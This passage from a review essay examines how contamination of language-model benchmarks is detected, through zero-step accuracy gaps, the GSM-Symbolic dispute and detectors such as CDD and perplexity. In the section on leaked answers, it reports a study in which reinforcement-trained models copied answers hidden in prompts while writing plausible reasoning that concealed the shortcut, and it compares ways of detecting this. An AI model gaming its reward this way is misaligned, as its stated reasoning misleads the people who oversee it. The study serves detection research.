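Sprague and colleagues did not test for contamination, but they considered how it might affect their conclusions. Like Lan and colleagues, they expected memorised answers to narrow the gap, which implies that it should be wider on new questions than on memorised ones.

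### The disputed GSM-Symbolic result

To find out whether memorisation could explain the results on GSM8K, Kurtulush repeated the test on 800 questions from *GSM-Symbolic*, which was made by changing the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K questions. Kurtulush predicted that memorisation "would flatten the gap under perturbation". The reasoning gap remained large for all three models, so Kurtulush concluded that they were not retrieving memorised answers.

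The formula given earlier for the probe splits the change in the reasoning gap into two parts, the fall in zero-step accuracy and the rise in full-reasoning accuracy:

| Change from GSM8K to GSM-Symbolic (points) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in zero-step accuracy | 3.9 | −0.4 | 9.5 |
| Rise in full-reasoning accuracy | −6.5 | 5.9 | −3.6 |
| **Change in reasoning gap** | **−2.6** | **5.5** | **5.9** |

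On the new questions, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 39.9% to 30.4% without reasoning and from 93.8% to 90.1% with it, so the gap grew from 53.9 to 59.8 points. A model that had memorised some final answers should show both the fall in zero-step accuracy and the wider gap, though Kurtulush counts the result as evidence against memorisation.

Kurtulush's prediction makes sense for a different kind of memorisation, in which a model has stored the worked solutions and can recite them only step by step. Such a model would do unusually well with reasoning on the original questions. Changing the numbers in those questions would lower its full-reasoning score and narrow the gap. Qwen2.5-7B shows a little of this pattern, although slightly harder questions could also explain it.

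The experiment does support the more modest conclusion that prior exposure to the questions isn't the main reason reasoning appears to help on GSM8K, since the gap is at least 59 points on the new questions for every model. But the models could easily have memorised some answers and still show a gap this large. Qwen2.5-32B would have to have memorised about 14% of the questions for memory to account for the whole fall of 9.5 points (9.5 ÷ 69.6, since recall helps only on questions the model would otherwise get wrong). That is within the limit of about 18% from the breakdown by steps.

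Kurtulush also finds the changes unremarkable compared with the falls of 0.3 to 9.2 points that *GSM-Symbolic* reports. But the models in *GSM-Symbolic* wrote out their steps, so a fall of 9.5 points without reasoning is a different measurement, and it is also slightly outside that range.

### Whether the fall shows memorisation

The two sets of questions don't form the matched pairs that the Zero-CoT Probe needs. If they did, the 9.5-point fall in Qwen2.5-32B's zero-step accuracy would be strong evidence, by the probe's logic, that the model had memorised part of GSM8K. The fall would be about four times the typical chance variation if the 1,600 questions were independent.

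The GSM8K score comes from the first 800 questions in the test split, while the GSM-Symbolic questions are variations on at most 100 originals. If those 100 are harder than average for Qwen, it will score lower on GSM-Symbolic even if it has memorised nothing. *GSM-Symbolic* avoids this problem in its own comparison by scoring the models on the same 100 originals.

Having so few originals also makes chance much more important. A model that can't solve one version of a problem will often fail on the other versions too, so 50 versions provide much less information than 50 separate problems. If *k* is the number of versions of each problem and *ρ* is the correlation between the results on two versions of the same problem, the typical chance variation in the score is larger by a factor of

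√(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Kurtulush took the questions for the main benchmarks "sequentially", meaning in file order. If the same was true here, *k* depends on how the file is arranged. The 5,000 questions consist of 50 versions of each of 100 problems. A file that lists one version of every problem before moving on to the next version would give 8 versions of all 100 problems. A file that lists all the versions of one problem together would give 50 versions of only 16 problems. With a *ρ* of 0.5, which is a guess, the effect on the result would be large:

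| Source of the 800 new questions | Typical chance variation in the fall | Fall of 9.5 points as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| 800 unrelated problems | 2.4 points | 4.0 |
| 100 problems, 8 versions each | 3.9 points | 2.5 |
| 16 problems, 50 versions each | 8.4 points | 1.1 |

The result could therefore be fairly strong evidence of a real fall, no evidence, or something in between, depending on how the file is ordered.

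Llama's results also suggest that the two sets differ in difficulty. Its full-reasoning accuracy rose from 73.6% on GSM8K to 79.5% on GSM-Symbolic. Changing the names and numbers in a question shouldn't make a model six points better at it, so the GSM-Symbolic sample was probably easier for Llama. The Qwen models' full-reasoning accuracy fell, so the sample may have been harder for them. The probe checks that full-reasoning accuracy is about the same on both sets, and this check fails for all three models.

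Llama's zero-step accuracy stayed almost the same, at 13.8% and 14.1%. A stable score suggests a clean model under the probe's logic, but this one is weak evidence either way because Llama had few correct answers to lose. If it had lost the same proportion as Qwen2.5-32B, about 24%, its score would have dropped by only 3.3 points, which is less than twice the typical chance variation even if the questions were independent. An easier sample could also have hidden a drop of that size. Llama's score is relevant to Qwen because larger numbers or more awkward sums in the new questions should have lowered both models' scores, but for the same reasons it adds little to the case against Qwen.

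The other evidence on GSM8K makes heavy memorisation less likely. Lan and colleagues found a gap of only 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math on the test split, and CoDeC scores for Qwen2.5-7B also suggest that the split is mostly clean. A 32-billion-parameter model could have memorised more than its smaller relatives, but a 9.5-point fall would be a surprisingly large difference.

A better version of the experiment would score each model on the 100 original questions and all 5,000 variations, compare the results problem by problem, and record how often wrong answers to the variations match the answers to the original questions. This would be easy to run, and cost is not an obstacle, since Kurtulush spent less than five dollars on computing for the main study.

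Even with matched problems, the gap can shrink on altered questions for reasons other than memorisation. Sprague and colleagues also used GSM8K-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K with larger ones. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 18.5% on GSM8K to 6.0% on GSM8K-Hard without reasoning, and from 85.4% to 34.4% with it, so the gap shrank from 66.9 points to 28.4. The simpler explanation is that the model makes mistakes with large numbers even when it writes out its steps, but the smaller gap would count as a sign of memorisation under Kurtulush's criterion.

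### Clues in the answer options

On MMLU and ARC, a model may do well without reasoning because the wording of the options reveals the answer. Kurtulush cites a result from Gururangan and colleagues (2018) on SNLI, a benchmark in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 67% of the time. Since it could not compare the two sentences, it must have relied on the wording that the benchmark's writers tended to use for each kind of answer.

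To exclude easy shortcuts, ARC-Challenge includes only questions that two simple programs got wrong, one that searched for matching text and one that relied on words that often occur together. In the 2018 paper that introduced it, no system did significantly better than guessing, which scores about 25%. The three models in Kurtulush's study score between 82% and 95% without reasoning. Kurtulush thinks MMLU and ARC are almost certainly in their training data, but says the improvement alone doesn't demonstrate it, since the models are also far more capable than those of 2018. High scores also leave little room for a gap between answers with and without reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B gets 94.5% of ARC-Challenge right without reasoning, so reasoning could add at most 5.5 points.

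One check is to show the model the answer options without the question. A score well above chance (25%) would mean it can get some answers without solving the problem. On an old benchmark, though, a model might also recognise the options and recall the answer that went with them. The check is more informative on newly written questions in the same style, which the model can't have memorised.

Factual questions are a more basic problem for the method. On GSM8K, an auditor can contrast recalling an answer with calculating it. But a model answers a question about plants and carbon dioxide by recall whether it learned the fact from a textbook or from the benchmark. Factual questions also have no numbers to change, so a reference question has to ask about another fact, which may be more or less widely known. A reference gap could then reflect how often each fact appears in ordinary text.

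Scoring errors can also distort the gap on multiple-choice tests. In an early draft, Kurtulush reported that reasoning made models much worse on MMLU and ARC. The scoring program had taken the first standalone capital letter from A to D in the reply as the answer, so it recorded "A" when a model discussed the options in order before choosing one. The losses disappeared after the program was corrected.

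### Answers leaked in the prompt

A model can also give an immediate correct answer because the prompt contains it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, leaked answers this way to study reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the intended task. They put the correct answer in front of each mathematics problem, where it looked like a question number, and then trained models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers.

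The models learned to copy the number while still writing plausible reasoning. One problem about a horse collecting carrots on a chessboard began with "0." The model calculated that the horse would end up with 2 carrots but then answered 0, without ever mentioning the number at the start of the prompt.

To detect this, Wang and colleagues made the model answer from shortened reasoning, as in Liu and colleagues' tests. They plotted the average reward against the percentage of reasoning kept and used the area under the curve as a score called TRACE. The area is 1 if the model is right at every cut-off point and close to 0 if it is right only once the reasoning is complete. A zero-step answer corresponds to the left end of the curve, where none of the reasoning is kept.

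They compared TRACE with a monitor, another language model that read the full reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. The measure was F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that really were hacks with the share of hacks that were flagged, and has a maximum of 1. For a model with three billion parameters, trained with the leak in every problem, the results were:

| F1 | TRACE | Monitor reading the reasoning |
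|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | nearly 1.0 | about 0.7 |
| Programming | 0.6 | below 0.1 |

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues report that TRACE improved on their strongest monitors by over 65% in mathematics and over 30% in programming. TRACE also worked when only about a quarter of the mathematics problems contained a leak, with F1 rising above 0.8.

Serial depth mattered here too. When Wang and colleagues disguised a leaked answer of 12 as "3×3+3", the models took longer to learn to exploit it and had to write out the calculation, which made the exploit easier for the monitor to detect.

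The same early success could come from a leak, a memorised answer or an easy question. Wang and colleagues identified the leaks by replacing the hint with a wrong number and checking whether the model then failed. An auditor who suspects that a prompt contains the answer can do the same. If the model's answer changes to the new number, it came from the prompt, but if it stays the same, it must have come from somewhere else, possibly memory.

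TRACE also needs a baseline, because some questions are easy enough to answer early without cheating. Wang and colleagues used the same model's average score before reinforcement learning and flagged responses that scored higher. They found that models trained on multiple-choice questions relied less on their written reasoning, probably because they could guess from the options. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of cheating on those tests. Developers checking for contamination often have a copy of the model from before it trained on the suspect data and could compare zero-step accuracy before and after, but outsiders rarely have one.

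## Contamination that leaves no memorised answer

A zero-step test can find contamination only if the model has learned to link the question to its answer, and training on test questions doesn't always teach it that link. In two experiments, researchers deliberately added benchmark questions to the training data, and existing detectors still missed much of the contamination. Neither experiment included a zero-step test, so we have to infer how one would have performed.

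### Looking for repeated outputs

Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tested CDD (Contamination Detection via output Distribution), the detector mentioned earlier. CDD looks for unusually similar replies because a model that has memorised a solution should keep producing it even when the tester adds randomness.

The tester first collects the model's greedy reply, in which every token is the most likely one. The tester then collects 50 more replies with random sampling on, and counts how many tokens would have to change to turn each one into the greedy reply. Only the first 100 tokens count. A reply is "close" if the number of changes is at most 5% of the length, or five changes for 100 tokens. The share of close replies is called peakedness:

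peakedness = close replies ÷ 50

If 17 of the 50 replies are close, peakedness is 0.34. CDD flags a question when its peakedness is above a threshold. Sela chose the threshold that best separated the contaminated questions from the clean ones, an advantage a real auditor would not have.

Sela used three small Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. For GSM8K, the training data was 300 ordinary questions plus 1, 5 or 10 copies of another 100, all with worked solutions. The detectors then had to distinguish those 100 questions from 100 that the models had not trained on. Sela ran similar trials with MATH and with HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks.

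Sela also varied how much of each model could change. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, while a method called LoRA freezes the model and trains a small add-on. The smaller add-on had about 0.2% as many parameters as the model, and the larger one 4% to 6%. These are some of the GSM8K results for the largest model after three passes through the data:

| Questions classified correctly | CDD | Perplexity |
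|---|---|---|
| Small add-on, 1 copy | 50% | 58% |
| Small add-on, 10 copies | 51% | 78% |
| Large add-on, 1 copy | 50% | 75% |
| Large add-on, 10 copies | 92% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning, 1 copy | 50% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning, 10 copies | 96% | 100% |

Across the three benchmarks, CDD got more than 55% right in only 7 of 27 conditions, where chance is 50%. Perplexity, which uses token probabilities to measure how unlikely a text is according to the model, did so in 26. With a single copy, which Sela considers the most realistic case, CDD never got above 53%.

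Model size and length of training must also contribute to the difference, which Sela attributes to the number of parameters that training can change. Full fine-tuning of the 160-million-parameter model changed all its parameters, but CDD was still at chance after three passes with ten copies. The large add-on to the biggest model had only 25 million parameters, and CDD got 92% right. Training the biggest model with the small add-on for 20 passes raised CDD's accuracy from 51% to 92%.

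### Repeating a solution and knowing its answer

In one contaminated question, Martha has 18 crayons, loses half of them and buys 20 more, so the correct answer is 29. After full fine-tuning on ten copies, the largest model repeated the training solution word for word. With the small add-on instead, it copied the style of the solutions but answered 42 in its greedy reply and 38 in a random one. Sela describes the model with the add-on as contaminated without having memorised the question.

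A zero-step test would probably find nothing in that model either, at least on this question, because the model gets the answer wrong even when it writes out steps. But this kind of contamination may do little to inflate a benchmark score. Sela measured how well the detectors worked but did not measure whether the models' scores rose.

In other cases, the two methods could disagree. CDD requires the model to repeat up to 100 tokens almost exactly, while a zero-step test requires only the final number. A model that has linked the crayons question to 29 could word its solution differently every time, so a zero-step test could detect the contamination when CDD does not. Another model might have memorised 29 only as the end of a passage that begins "In the beginning, Martha lost". It would then recite the solution perfectly but might fail when it has to give the answer first.

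Perplexity's success also gives only limited support to zero-step tests. Sela calculated perplexity from the text of the question, so it shows that the model is familiar with the question but not that it has stored the answer. The Zero-CoT Probe's token-probability scores use the probability of the answer instead, so they could miss contamination that perplexity detects.

A different output-only test might catch a memorised solution. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that greater sampling randomness and longer solutions hurt contaminated models disproportionately. It suggests that auditors could vary the randomness and measure how quickly accuracy falls. This test is still a proposal, and the evidence comes from models with at most 344 million parameters and a single benchmark, MATH.

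### Reasoning models trained on the test

The models in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* are much larger, and their scores did rise. The researchers trained models on half the questions from each of six mathematics and science benchmarks, including AIME and GPQA, and left out the other half. The training questions came with worked solutions by the reasoning model QwQ-32B.

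They studied contamination at two points in a model's development. In the first set of trials, they contaminated ordinary models while turning them into reasoning models. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 38.4% on the benchmarks after training on clean worked solutions and 47.2% when the training also included the test questions.

Several detectors could find this contamination at first. The best one, which compares the model's token probabilities with another model's, scored 89, where 50 is chance. After 156 steps of reinforcement learning on clean questions, its score fell to 72, and a simpler token-probability detector fell from 75 to 51. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to clipping, a rule in many reinforcement-learning methods that limits how far one update can change the model. In a shorter run without clipping, the simpler detector still scored 73, compared with 61 when clipping was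 used.

The models still benefited from contamination. After reinforcement learning on clean questions, the contaminated Qwen model averaged 45.6%, five points more than a model trained on clean data in both stages.

In the second set of trials, the researchers started with finished reasoning models and trained them only on the test questions and solutions, going through them seven times. They then tried ten detectors, including CDD, question completion, comparisons with reworded questions and several token-probability methods:

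| Starting model | Average score before | Average score after | Best of ten detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.4% | 60.1% | 62.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.4% | 57.1% | 56.6 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 42.5% | 47.3% | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.8% | 69.2% | 65.6 |

The last column's scores are optimistic, because they come from the best detector for each model, chosen after the results were known. CDD scored between 50 and 56. Detection was easier on questions that need less reasoning. On MMLU-Pro questions about subjects such as law and history, the best detector reached 76 for the 14B model.

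### Whether the models learned methods

The researchers suggest that the models learned knowledge and ways of reasoning that carry over to similar questions, instead of memorising particular solutions. Their evidence is that the models gave higher probabilities to their own replies after the training, by about the same amount on both halves of the benchmarks. Most detectors look for a difference between trained and untrained questions, so they find little if the probabilities rise by similar amounts on both.

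That evidence is indirect, because a model could become more confident on every question just by adopting the style of QwQ-32B's solutions. The published benchmark scores combine the two halves, so the Llama-based model's gain of about 12 points could mean 12 points on each half, or 24 on the trained half and none on the other. Separate scores would show how much of the gain carried over to the untrained half.

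Spiesberger and colleagues did report them separately for Olmo 3, in the MBPP trial described earlier and in similar trials with ZebraLogic and MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. All the training used worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5.

| Training data | Gain on trained half | Gain on other half |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | about 20 points | about 20 points |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 11.5 points | 6.5 points |
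| MBPP, exact copies | 17 points | 9 points |
| MBPP, altered copies | 2 points | 7 points |

Memorised answers can't explain the gains on the half of the benchmark left out of training. On MuSR, they may not explain much of the gain on the trained half either, since it was no larger than the gain on the half left out.

Training on test questions doesn't always have this effect. In the models that Lan and colleagues contaminated, full-reasoning accuracy hardly changed on the held-out half. One possible reason is that MuSR's puzzles resemble each other more than olympiad problems do, so a method learned from one is more useful on the next. Qwen2.5-Math had also trained heavily on mathematics beforehand, so it had fewer methods left to learn.

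### Whether a zero-step test would catch it

What a zero-step test can find depends on what the model keeps from its training:

| What the model keeps | Are repeated replies nearly identical? | Is there a reference gap without written steps? |
|---|---|---|
| A link from the question to the answer | Not necessarily | Yes |
| The solution, as a passage to recite | Yes | Perhaps not |
| A method that works on similar questions | No | No |

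These are expectations, not measurements, and a model can keep more than one of these things. In the last case, if learning the method helps at all without written steps, it should help equally with the original and renumbered questions.

Results from Lan and colleagues suggest that models trained on worked solutions often memorise the answers too. Their contaminated models had trained on full solutions, and the probe still flagged them. They also contaminated Qwen3-8B with three reworded versions of each question and three with different numbers, which gave it more chance to learn the method. Without reasoning, it answered 39.2% of the original questions correctly and 28.6% of the reference questions, a gap of 10.6 points.

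However, Lan and colleagues did not test any of these contaminated models in a long-reasoning mode. Qwen2.5-Math writes solutions of ordinary length, and they ran Qwen3-8B with its separate reasoning stage switched off. The solutions in the *Fragility* experiments could run to thousands of tokens. The text before the answer in such a solution usually makes the answer easy to predict, so training may do little to strengthen a direct link from the question to the answer. But this is also true of short solutions, and training on those still produced a direct link in Lan and colleagues' models.

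Long-reasoning training does seem to reduce another kind of recall. In Wu and colleagues' completion test, the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the endings of 54.6% of MATH-500 questions. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, ran the same test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek built from that model, and found that it completed only 2.6%. Anand says this result is consistent with, but doesn't prove, contamination that the test can no longer detect. The test measures recall of the question, not the answer, so this isn't direct evidence about zero-step tests.

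Running the Zero-CoT Probe on the contaminated reasoning models would be a better test. OlympiadBench, the largest of the six benchmarks, has 337 questions in each half. By the earlier sample-size formula, that is enough to detect an accuracy gap of about six points in 80% of audits. The half the models were not trained on would be the control. If accuracy with full reasoning rose on both halves but neither showed a reference gap, the models would have learned something useful without storing many answers.

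### Whether a gain that carries over is contamination

Researchers disagree about what to call that result. Lan and colleagues think the probe is right not to flag a model that does equally well on new versions of the questions. They regard this kind of training as ordinary data augmentation (adding varied examples to help a model learn), so they think the higher benchmark score reflects real ability.

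Spiesberger and colleagues call the same kind of gain "shallow generalization" when it extends to unseen questions from the benchmark but not to related benchmarks. They consider a score misleading when training on near-copies of the test raises it without improving the broader ability. They estimated that 4 in 10,000 items in real training data are semantic duplicates of test questions. When they mixed altered MuSR questions into training data at that rate, accuracy on held-out MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5.

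The evidence that the gains are shallow is weaker than the evidence that they exist. The related benchmark for MuSR was TrueDetective, which may have been too hard to show an improvement, since Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it. For ZebraLogic, which consists of logic puzzles, the related benchmark was ARC-Challenge, which tests science. HumanEval is a closer match for MBPP, since both consist of short programming tasks.

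The test questions were in the training data, so these models are literally contaminated, whatever they learned from them. The disagreement is about what their scores mean. For someone who wants a model to solve puzzles like MuSR's, a 20-point gain on unseen puzzles is a real improvement. But people usually treat a benchmark score as evidence of something broader, and compare it with the scores of models that may not have been trained on similar puzzles. For that purpose, Spiesberger and colleagues' objection is stronger, even if the model has memorised no answers.

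A reference set can't show whether a gain is shallow, because its questions are designed to use the same methods as the benchmark. An auditor would need a different benchmark of the same ability, hard enough to leave room for improvement but not so hard that the model is guessing. The auditor could then compare several models on both benchmarks to see whether the suspect model is unusually good at only one.
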